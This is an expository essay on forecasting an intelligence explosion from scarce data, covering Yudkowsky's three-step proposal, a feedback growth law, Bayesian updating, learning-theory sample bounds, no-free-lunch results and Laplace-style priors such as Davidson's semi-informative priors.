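# Forecasting an intelligence explosion from scarce data: what formal priors and statistical learning can deliver

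## The forecasting problem and the statistical ideas it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that AI itself drives. The idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He also called such a machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, according to a page of quotations (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), but none was built by then.

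*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic speed-up of AI progress, caused by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Most current work shares this definition. The paper focuses on speed-ups driven by software alone, because a better AI system can be put to work on AI research almost immediately, while new chips need factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues judge that, as of September 2026, the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though gains from the newest systems were probably approaching it.

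A forecaster would like to know how probable an intelligence explosion is, when it would come and how fast it would run. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but there has never been an intelligence explosion to count. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to forecast anyway. Yudkowsky guessed that it would yield a few crude yes-or-no answers, provided that the shortage of data did not make the work fail altogether. Assessing that guess requires some statistics and one equation.

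### Updating on evidence

Most formal work on the question is Bayesian. The forecaster spreads probability over a set of hypotheses and moves it about as evidence comes in. The probabilities at the start are the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that this evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. Multiply the two for each hypothesis, divide by the total so that the results add up to one, and the outcome is the posterior. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and data D:

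P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / Σ P(H′) × P(D | H′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis on the forecaster's list.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster tracks how long AI software takes to double in quality and considers three possibilities: doubling times tend to lengthen (fading growth), stay about the same (steady growth), or shorten (accelerating growth). The measurements are noisy, and the newest one puts the latest doubling time at least 10% below the one before.

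| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the observation | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Accelerating | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The probability of acceleration has risen from 20% to 35%. Steady growth is still the most probable, because noise alone produces a reading like this fairly often, and the observation is less than twice as probable under acceleration as under steady growth. The result also depends a good deal on the starting probabilities. A second forecaster who began with 60% on fading, 35% on steady and 5% on accelerating growth would end with about 12% on acceleration after the same measurement.

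The rows of the table are the forecaster's model space, and the update only moves probability among them. Because the update multiplies each prior probability, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes this exception in its tutorial when explaining how surprising evidence can raise a theory's probability. Leaving a hypothesis out of the table has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero.

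Sometimes no hypothesis on the list describes the real process. Statisticians call this misspecification, which Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, defines as the case where no value of the model's parameters would generate data in the way the world does. Jewson warns that more data weakens the influence of the prior but generally does not cure misspecification. The posterior instead concentrates on the hypotheses that come closest. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that the closest available approximation to the data may still be far off on the quantities the scientist cares about.

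When the unknown is a number, such as a growth rate or a date, the posterior is a probability distribution over its possible values. A 90% credible interval is a range that contains the unknown with posterior probability 0.9. Errors in the prior and the model space carry over to the interval, so a narrow interval can result from plentiful data or from strong assumptions.

### The feedback law

Chan and colleagues reach their equation in two moves. They start from a formula that economists use for innovation:

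dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, E is effective research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which quality rises. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour increases that rate, which depends partly on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as quality rises.

The second step assumes full automation, with AI systems doing all the research and supplying labour in proportion to their quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. This is easiest to defend when A measures how efficiently the systems run, because halving the computing power that each automated researcher needs lets the same hardware run twice as many. When A measures the systems' capabilities, the proportionality is an assumption that Chan and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence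 Explosions*, objects that when A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. The efficiency version may still serve as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

Substituting kA for E and collecting the powers gives the law in the form that Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use:

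dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c × A^ε. The sign of ε (epsilon) determines whether this rate rises, stays constant or falls as A grows.

Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes two years. If ε is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever quality doubles, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is hyperbolic growth, and it occurs for any ε above zero, though the doublings shorten more slowly when ε is small. If ε is 0, the growth rate does not depend on quality, every doubling takes two years, and growth is exponential. If ε is −1, the doublings take two years, then four, then eight. Quality still rises by the same absolute amount every year, but its proportional growth rate falls.

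The literature more often states the threshold in terms of the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is the number of doublings of software quality produced by each doubling of research input. Since ε = β(r − 1) and β is positive, ε is above zero exactly when r is above 1. Better software enlarges the automated workforce, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so progress speeds up. When r equals 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays constant, and when r is below 1, the difficulty grows faster and progress slows.

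For positive ε the formula becomes infinite at a finite date, T* = 1/(ε c A₀^ε), where A₀ is the initial software quality. Li and colleagues call such a date the explosion time, though hardly anyone reads it as a prediction of infinite progress. Chan and colleagues treat it as the point where the model breaks down, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ord compares hyperbolic growth with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process very well but later turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve. A hyperbola could likewise fit for a short time and across a very large range of capability.

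An r above 1 today may also never lead to years of progress within months, which Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion requires. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a formal definition that counts any sustained proportional rise in the growth rate, even if the rise is slow. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so with ε at 0.05, a tenfold speed-up needs about 66 doublings of software quality. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation and physics set limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

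Then there is the shape of the law itself. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, which grows faster than any exponential and yet never becomes infinite at a finite date. It is not a mere curiosity. It could arise if A counted the AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. But no value of ε produces it. In the power-law family, everything faster than exponential has an explosion time, so a forecaster who treats ε as the only unknown has already given probability zero to Ord's curve. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + ε, so the r in that paper is a different quantity from the returns to research effort.)

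### Yudkowsky's three steps

Yudkowsky's proposal starts with the competing stances in the debate and does not depend on any one equation. Step One is to turn each stance separately into growth curves, functions that relate cumulative investment to output, that are precise enough to calculate the stance's consequences.

One such stance, which Yudkowsky labels the "intelligence fizzle", holds that each linear gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back log(w), and reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log(w)). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later rounds don't change the figure at that precision. Stated in this form, the stance can be checked against the records. Computer chess supports it, because a fixed program needs exponentially more computing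 power to make linear gains in rating. Human evolution is harder to reconcile with it, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Part of Step One is to have each side state which of these observations would rule out which of its curves.

Step Two expresses the stances in one common model, a shared set of curves from which a reader could construct any of them. Its main product would be a large table of assumptions, the outcomes they lead to, and the historical observations that critics cite against them. Yudkowsky wanted no verdicts at this stage. The feedback law contributes a small part of this model by representing fading, steady and explosive growth as different values of one parameter.

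In Step Three, the most ambitious step, the modeller sets up a model space broad enough to contain something like reality, weights the hypotheses by simplicity and regularity, updates them on history, and samples from the updated distribution to get a probability for any question. Yudkowsky gives a good test for breadth. If the true curve turned out to be hyperbolic right up to its upper bound, the model space should already contain a combination of assumptions that could have produced it. He adds in a footnote that many important theorems of Bayesian probability do not apply when nothing like reality is in the hypothesis space.

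Historical evidence rules out some combinations of curves and makes others more probable. Yudkowsky insists that this differs from finding the single best-fitting curve, which would require more knowledge than anyone has about, for example, how hard it was for natural selection to produce humans. The modeller should also ask what assumptions are needed to get a narrow prediction, and whether they are believable.

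If the modellers do Step Three wisely, and if it does not "founder on the basic difficulties of formal statistical learning when data is scarce", Yudkowsky expects it to produce mostly qualitative answers to a few questions, a "handful of yeses and nos", and no narrow credible intervals about how the process will run. Yudkowsky already believed, on the basis of informal argument, that an explosion would happen, but joked about being unable to put its speed at 120,000 "nanofooms" per second ("foom" is slang for a sudden AI take-off). Yudkowsky thought early attempts at a formal model would more probably give the answer "Dunno" than a yes.

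Scarce data might answer a yes-or-no question even when they cannot give a precise estimate, because a wide interval can lie entirely on one side of a threshold. If the 90% credible interval for r runs from 1.1 to 3.2, the speed of an explosion is very uncertain, but the case for acceleration is fairly strong. With an interval from 0.7 to 2.1, it is unclear even whether progress would accelerate. Both intervals are among the published estimates for different subfields of AI research that Chan and colleagues report. Getting a yes-or-no answer therefore depends on where the interval falls as well as on its width, and careful modelling cannot guarantee that it falls well clear of 1.

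### Three kinds of scarcity

"Scarce data" covers three different shortages, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The most obvious problem is that an intelligence explosion has never happened, so there is no base rate. The forecaster has to borrow a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar enough to count. Yudkowsky describes three attempts that disagreed. The economist Robin Hanson chose the great transitions in growth (animal brains, humans, farming, industry) and inferred that the next one would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, and expected it to continue. A participant in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky took the disagreement as a sign that all three were extrapolating from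 cases too different from the event they were forecasting.

Still, it is sometimes possible to forecast accurately without a precedent. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Fermi had calculated beforehand that the pile of uranium and graphite would reach the critical point between its 56th and 57th layers. As the control rod came out for the last time, he predicted that the neutron count would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Fermi had no earlier reactors to learn from, but he had a theory of neutrons and uranium atoms and measured values to put into it. Yudkowsky, who tells the story, is clear that no one has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine.

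The second shortage is of data, because the records that might supply the measured values are few and noisy. For the feedback law, these values are λ and β, which researchers have to infer from the history of AI and its subfields. Chan and colleagues describe problems with the estimates they use, which come from Ho and Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill approximate research labour by counting the distinct authors who have published in a field. Too narrow a definition of the field leaves out outsiders who also drove its progress, while too broad a definition includes people who did not. The estimates also track how efficiently developers train AI systems, but the number of automated researchers a company could employ depends more directly on the cost of running those systems.

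Better records would improve only some of this. Over the period that the estimates cover, software quality and the computing power available for AI research both grew rapidly, so gains that seem to come from better ideas may be due in large part to more computing power. Statisticians would call this an identifiability problem, because the data cannot separate the two explanations, even in principle, while their causes move together. Another decade of data with the same pattern would not separate them either. It would help more to know how companies divide their research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues argue, but much of the information policymakers need exists only inside the companies.

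The third shortage would remain even with long, clean records, because those records would come from the regime that an explosion would end. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. They had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When the Federal Reserve stopped doing so to push unemployment lower, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the curve shifted. The old data were accurate, but they described behaviour under the earlier policy.

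Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Moore's Law. Its doubling time reflects human engineers thinking at human speed, so it may not hold once the engineers are programs running on the chips they design. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that their own equation may not hold for enormous amounts of research labour, because economists have checked models of this type against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an explosion could produce.

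Lucas's remedy was to look for quantities that underlie the observed trend and stay constant when the regime changes. Hanson distrusted this approach for forecasting an intelligence explosion. He argued that new abstractions are easy to invent, and that people should first show that they work on similar cases with plenty of data to check them against. The objection has some merit, because nobody observes these underlying quantities directly. Yudkowsky concedes that the underlying difficulty of making better computer chips, for example, shows up mainly in how quickly human engineers overcame it.

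## How much a small sample can teach

Even if a forecaster accepts some set of records as relevant, it is unclear how strong a conclusion they can support. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from past cases work on new ones, can quantify this. Its basic results concern yes-or-no questions. For example, a case might be one subfield of AI over one period, and the question might be whether progress there was faster than in the period before. A model is any rule for predicting the answer from facts known in advance, and its error is the share of future cases it gets wrong.

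The usual goal is to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), an idea the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines this as producing, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose error is at most a small number η. Most papers write ε for this number, but η avoids a clash with the growth exponent. The sample complexity is the smallest number of cases with which some method can reach the goal.

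### The price of a model space

The analysis is easiest when the model space M is finite and contains a perfect model, and the cases come independently from one fixed distribution. The forecaster throws out every model that gets a case wrong and picks any survivor. This can fail only if a model with error above η survives by luck.

A bad model gets a random case right with probability below 1 − η, so it gets n cases right with probability below (1 − η)^n, which is at most e^(−ηn). There are at most |M| bad models. The probability that at least one of them survives is therefore at most |M| × e^(−ηn). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

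n ≥ (ln|M| + ln(1/δ)) / η

With 1,000 models and both η and δ at 0.05, the right-hand side is (6.91 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 198 observations.

The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of |M|, so even a million models need only about 336 observations. Halving η, however, doubles the requirement. For the sample sizes that forecasters of AI progress often have, the bound is close to useless. With three models and ten cases, it guarantees at 95% confidence only that the surviving model's error is at most 41%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

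That number assumes the list contains a perfect model, which nobody expects for AI progress. Without one, every model makes mistakes, so a single mistake no longer disqualifies a model. The forecaster can only choose the model with the fewest mistakes in the sample, a method called empirical risk minimisation. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) states that with |M| models and n observations, the chosen model's error exceeds the best model's by at most √(ln|M| / 2n), on average over samples. Keeping the excess to five percentage points with 1,000 models takes about 1,382 observations. This is far more than the case with a perfect model requires, because the forecaster now has to tell a model that is wrong 30% of the time from one that is wrong 35% of the time, and the noise in an observed frequency shrinks only with the square root of the sample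 size.

The guarantee is also relative to the best available model. If that model is wrong 30% of the time, those 1,382 observations bring the forecaster's error rate to about 35%, and more data cannot bring it below 30%. This is the learning-theory counterpart of Jewson's warning that more data generally does not fix a misspecified model.

### Model spaces with infinitely many members

A growth law with an adjustable exponent is an infinite set of models, one for each value of the exponent, so ln|M| is infinite. Learning theory replaces ln|M| with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of cases on which the model space can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

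There are infinitely many rules of the form "progress accelerates in a field if AI does more than a share x of the research", one for each x, but their d is only 1. For a single field, some values of x give yes and others give no. But for two fields with AI shares of 20% and 60%, no x gives yes for the first and no for the second. If the rule is instead that AI's share must be between x and y, d is 2, because such rules can produce any pattern on two fields with different shares, but never yes, no, yes on three in order of AI share. In these examples d equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't true in general. A family of sine waves with one adjustable frequency has infinite d, because some frequency will match any pattern on any number of suitably chosen cases.

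Leaving out constant factors, the number of observations needed in the worst case grows as

(d + ln(1/δ)) / η if the space contains a perfect model, and

(d + ln(1/δ)) / η² if it need not.

Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) state in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that these are the best possible rates. They examine how much of the extra data required by the second formula is due to noise. They suppose that a fixed rule determines every answer, with no randomness, but that the rule may lie outside the model space. If there is a limit to how many possible cases any two models in the space disagree on, the required sample size again grows with 1/η; otherwise it still grows with 1/η². Two thresholds on a continuous scale disagree on every point between them, which is infinitely many possible cases. So a forecaster with a continuously adjustable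 model might need the larger sample even with perfect measurements.

If d is infinite, no sample is large enough to give a guarantee. For any n, the space can produce every pattern of answers on some set of 2n cases. After the forecaster has seen n of them, the space still contains a model that fits those n for every possible set of answers to the rest.

This is a problem for Yudkowsky's Step Three, because the broad model space it requires increases the amount of data needed. Weighting the models by simplicity, as Yudkowsky proposes, helps to a degree. If the forecaster gives each model a weight w in advance, with weights that add up to one, and allots it a share w of the permitted failure probability δ, the term ln|M| in the first bound becomes ln(1/w). A huge space then requires little extra data, provided that the true model has a large weight, which depends on the choice of prior.

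### Seventy years without an explosion

The same reasoning applies to an event that has never happened. Counting from the mid-1950s, AI has been a research field for about 70 years without an intelligence explosion. Suppose that every year had the same probability p of starting one, independently of the other years. The probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at the 95% confidence level:

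n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same result follows from the first bound in this section when the list has only one model ("it never happens"), since ln 1 is zero and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.

After 70 years without an intelligence explosion, the upper limit on the annual rate is about 4%. At that rate, the chance of an explosion within the next ten years would be about 35%, but a rate of zero also fits the record. Lowering the limit to 1% would take a record of 300 years without an explosion. Counting in months instead of years doesn't help, because 840 months give a limit of 0.36% a month, which is again about 4% a year.

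The record is very strong evidence against a constant rate of 20% a year, under which 70 quiet years would have a probability of about one in six million. But it can't distinguish between "never" and "quite possibly this decade", which is the range that people argue about. The 95% means that under any rate above 4%, such a long quiet spell would have had a probability below 5%. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below 4%, which can't be calculated without a prior.

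This result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. In 1960 no program could contribute much to AI research, so that year barely tested whether AI can speed up its own improvement. If a forecaster counts only the last three years as real trials, the limit is 63% a year, using the exact calculation because the approximation 3/n is poor for such a small n. The other 67 years lower the limit only if they are assumed to be trials of the same kind.

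### No free lunch

A well-known theorem implies that we can't avoid such assumptions and let the data decide. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, loosely speaking, for any two learning methods there are "as many" possible truths for which the first does better as for which the second does.

In a precise version, there is a finite number m of possible cases, each with a yes-or-no answer. A learning situation is a probability distribution over cases and their answers. A learning algorithm turns a sample of n cases, with n smaller than m, into a rule for answering the others. Its off-training-set error is the probability that the rule gets a case wrong, given that the case was not in the sample. Every algorithm's off-training-set error, averaged over samples and over a uniform distribution of learning situations, is exactly 1/2.

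Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with three breakfasts, each either tasty or not, which gives eight possible histories. Any rule that predicts each breakfast from the ones before it makes no mistakes in one of these histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. So a rule that expects the past pattern to continue has the same record over all eight histories as a rule that expects the opposite.

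Wolpert illustrates the theorem with cross-validation, which tests methods on data held back from their training and chooses the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation chooses the one that does worst, and by the theorem it wins as often as cross-validation does. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) grants that it is hard to construct a case in which anti-cross-validation wins, or to imagine a scientist who would prefer it.

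The theorem's weak point is its uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount a 1995 objection by Rao and colleagues that if every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, then by definition nobody can learn anything, so it's not surprising that all methods do equally badly. Wolpert answers that the theorem does not recommend a uniform distribution. The real distribution may well be non-uniform, but that alone gives no reason to prefer one method over another, since it could favour either. A method's defender has to argue that the world is non-uniform in a way that favours that method.

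Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this misplaces the burden of proof, because they see no reason to assume any probability distribution over possible worlds, let alone a uniform one. Without that assumption, only a weaker theorem holds, which says that every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. They argue that standard methods don't conflict with this theorem, because those methods use a model space as well as data. Given enough data relative to the size of the space, empirical risk minimisation gets close to the best model in it, while the opposite method, which picks the model with the most mistakes, gets close to the worst. This is a good reason to prefer empirical risk minimisation, whatever the model space.

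That seems right as a defence of the methods, but the forecaster still has the harder problem of justifying a model space. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) says that these algorithms can be justified relative to a model space, but that no model space has an absolute justification. Someone who forecasts AI progress by extending a trend line has chosen a model space in which trends continue. The data can show which trend line fits best, but not whether that model space was a good choice. Wolpert and the critics agree on this point.

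Researchers still disagree about what the bounds deliver. Wolpert argued in 1996 that a small observed error, a low VC dimension and a large sample do not together make a small off-training-set error, meaning error on cases outside the sample, highly probable. The usual bounds count error over all cases, including those already seen, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the two kinds of error are often nearly equal in practice. Wolpert's later paper adds that the bounds hold the unknown truth fixed and average over samples, whereas the forecaster has one known sample and wants to know the truth. This is an old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians, and it also came up on a small scale with the rule of three.

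### When the future follows a different distribution

The first bound relies on two assumptions that may not hold for an intelligence explosion. Its derivation multiplied together one factor of 1 − η for each past case, which is valid only if the cases are independent. It then applied the same η to future cases, which is valid only if past and future cases come from the same distribution. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, notes that most of the guarantees in the field assume that the learning environment does not change.

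Successive years of AI progress build on one another, so their independence is doubtful. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention that the guarantees can be extended to stationary processes, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, "but not much beyond". This extension might cover some records from before an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't cover the explosion itself, which is by definition a large change in how AI progress behaves.

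In one hypothetical model, software quality doubles every two years forever. In another, it doubles every two years until AI does half of the research, and then each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Both models assign the same probability to any observation made before that point, so a forecaster who starts with odds of four to one on the first model will still have those odds however many such observations they collect.

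Learning theorists have studied the general problem under the names domain adaptation and transfer learning. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a model trained on one distribution can be expected to work on another. A bound from this line of work, in the form given by Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, holds with high probability for a model learned only from n old cases:

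new error ≤ best possible new error + 2C√(d/n) + 2 × drift + 2 × shift

The best possible new error is the lowest error that any model in the space could achieve in the new regime, and C is a constant. Drift measures how much the answers change between regimes when the circumstances are the same. Shift measures how much the circumstances differ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Only the square-root term shrinks as n grows. If drift and shift are both 0.1, they add 0.4 to the bound however many old cases there are. If the new regime consists entirely of circumstances that never occurred before, such as AI doing all the research, shift equals 1 and the bound exceeds 2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is then uninformative.

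A useless upper bound doesn't prove that the forecast will be bad, but there are also lower bounds. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (2020) studies linear models and simple neural networks, and finds that if there is any real distance between the old task and the new one, even infinitely many old samples do not bring the guaranteed error down to zero. Beyond a certain point, only samples from the new task reduce it, and a forecaster has none before an intelligence explosion. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the required sample can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related and with a small model space that contains a perfect model for the new task.

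*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) introduced a measure of how much old data is worth, the transfer exponent, usually written ρ (rho). In the version used by *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), n old observations are worth about n^(1/ρ) new ones. When ρ is 1, old observations are as good as new ones. When ρ is 2, it takes about 39,000 old observations to replace 198 new ones, and when ρ is 4, it takes about 1.5 billion. If ρ is finite, any model that is nearly perfect on old cases is also nearly the best possible on new ones. For the two invented growth models, ρ is infinite, because a forecaster can fit the past perfectly with either one and be completely wrong about what follows.

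The exponent can also be below 1, and then old observations are worth more than new ones. This may happen if the old cases lie closer to the boundary between yes and no. So we could learn more about where that boundary lies from a few fields of research in which progress was on the verge of accelerating than from many fields far beyond it. This is a reason to look for informative cases as well as more cases.

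Forecasters may also be able to combine a long record from the old regime with a few early observations from the new one, for example from laboratories where AI already does much of the research. *Help Me Help You* (2024) finds that under weak transfer, the best achievable rate of learning depends on the information in only one of the two datasets, so combining them adds little. Under strong transfer, the datasets complement each other and learning is much faster. Which case applies depends on how the two distributions are related, and before a transition forecasters can mostly only guess at that.

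### When a few observations are enough

All of these sample sizes are worst cases, and ten observations can still teach something. The figure of 198 allows for bad models with error rates only slightly above 5%, because those are the hardest to detect. If every bad model on the list of 1,000 instead gets half of all cases wrong, each observation eliminates about half of the bad models that remain, and 15 observations are enough for the same 95% confidence. If the bad models get 90% of cases wrong, 5 are enough.

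A small sample can distinguish between stances whose predictions differ sharply. This is an argument for Yudkowsky's Step One, in which each side makes its stance precise enough to calculate its consequences. But the predictions have to differ about something observable now, and people who know the historical record will tend to build stances that fit it, so their predictions will differ mostly about the future.

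Strong assumptions about the form of the law can reduce the data needed even further. Under the feedback law, the proportional growth rate of software quality, A, is c × A^ε, where c and ε are unknown. Suppose a forecaster measures a growth rate of 20% a year, and then 40% a year after A has risen fourfold. The rate has doubled while A has quadrupled, so 4^ε = 2 and ε = 1/2. If the law is correct and the measurements are exact, two observations are enough to determine both unknowns.

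Noisy measurements give a less exact answer, but it may still be useful. If each growth rate could be off by a fifth in either direction, ε lies between 0.21 and 0.79, so it is still positive. If the second measurement had been 25% a year, the range would have been −0.13 to 0.45, which includes zero.

But we have less reason to trust the feedback law than Fermi had to trust his theory. We can choose values of c and ε to fit any two growth rates, including rates produced by a different law such as Ord's A log A, so two measurements can't test the law. A third could begin to test it, but only over the range of A that the measurements cover, and the forecast is about levels of A that nobody has reached.

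## Priors that the data cannot correct

By the rule of three, 70 years without an intelligence explosion put an upper limit of about 4% on a constant yearly rate. Estimating the probability of an explosion in the next decade also requires a prior, and with so little data, the estimate depends mostly on that prior.

### One record, three forecasts

Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that if the sun has risen on each of the last N mornings, the probability that it will rise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). *Derivation of Laplacian Smoothing* (Davis, 2021) retraces the argument with a weighted coin. The argument applies equally well to an event that has never happened.

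Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability p of producing the event. Laplace expressed ignorance about p with a uniform prior, under which p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.90 and 0.91. The likelihood of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n. The area under that curve is 1/(n + 1), so dividing by it gives the posterior density, (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The probability that the next m trials are quiet too is the average of (1 − p)^m over this posterior:

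P(no event in the next m trials) = ∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n+m) dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After n trials without the event, the chance that it occurs in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). If the event occurred in s of the n trials, the chance is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without, and then taking the observed frequency.

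The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and 1, whose density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Using it is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to the data, so after s successes in n trials the estimated chance of success on the next trial is (s + ½)/(n + 1). *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives this form for coin flips. After many trials with no successes, the estimate is about half the one from Laplace's rule.

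After 70 years without an intelligence explosion, the uniform prior gives a probability of 1 − 71/81, or about 12%, that one will occur in the next ten years. The Jeffreys prior gives about 6%.

The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial. Discoveries come from research rather than the passage of time, so although calendar years are convenient, a trial could be a unit of research effort, such as one person working for a year. If cumulative effort triples over the next decade, the number of trials will grow from n to 3n, and the uniform prior puts the probability of a success in that decade at 1 − (n + 1)/(3n + 1), which is about 67% for any large n.

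| Prior | Trial | Probability in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One year | 12% |
| Jeffreys | One year | 6% |
| Uniform | One unit of research effort, with cumulative effort tripling | 67% |

All three results come from the same record, and each rests on a choice that somebody could defend as neutral, so together they show how sensitive the method is to that choice. Nobody should adopt any of them as a forecast.

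One problem with using trials is that the forecast depends on how long each trial is, but this can be fixed. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Letting the trials become infinitely short removes this discrepancy. If nothing has happened during a time T, the chance that nothing happens during a further time t is then 1/(1 + t/T).

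For the 70-year record, the formula only raises the probability for the next decade from 12.3% to 12.5%. It doesn't remove the larger discrepancy, because if T and t measure research effort instead of time, t/T is 2 and the answer is again 67%. The formula makes the length of the unit irrelevant, but the forecaster still has to choose what to measure.

If effort keeps tripling every decade, a forecaster who uses this rule will give 67% to the next decade every time, even after a thousand years of failure. If the forecaster counts in years instead, the chance of no explosion in the next m years, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), goes to zero as m grows, so the uniform prior gives probability 1 to an explosion happening eventually. Suppose a more cautious forecaster starts with 20% on "never" and spreads the other 80% uniformly over p. Seventy years without an explosion had a probability of 1 under "never"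 and only 1/71 under the uniform prior, so "never" rises to about 95%. The chance of an explosion in the next decade is then 0.7%, compared with 12% under the uniform prior alone.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the fullest application of this method to AI. It forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more than the human would cost. AGI would not be an intelligence explosion, though it could start one. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when the field began, and has heard only how much research effort and computing power went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

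After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that it will arrive in the next 16. Davidson rejects this estimate because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have started with a much lower probability.

In Davidson's framework the forecaster sets four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes (Laplace's imaginary observations) determines how fast failures lower that chance. The start date determines when failures begin to count, and the trial definition says what a trial is. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the formulas after n failures are

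P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (N + n)

P(success within the next m trials) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central value is N = 300, so the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. That probability is 8.9% with N = 100 and 1.5% with N = 1,000. The 64 failures provide very little evidence for choosing between these values. A forecaster who starts with equal weights on N = 100 and N = 1,000 ends with weights of 39% and 61%, respectively.

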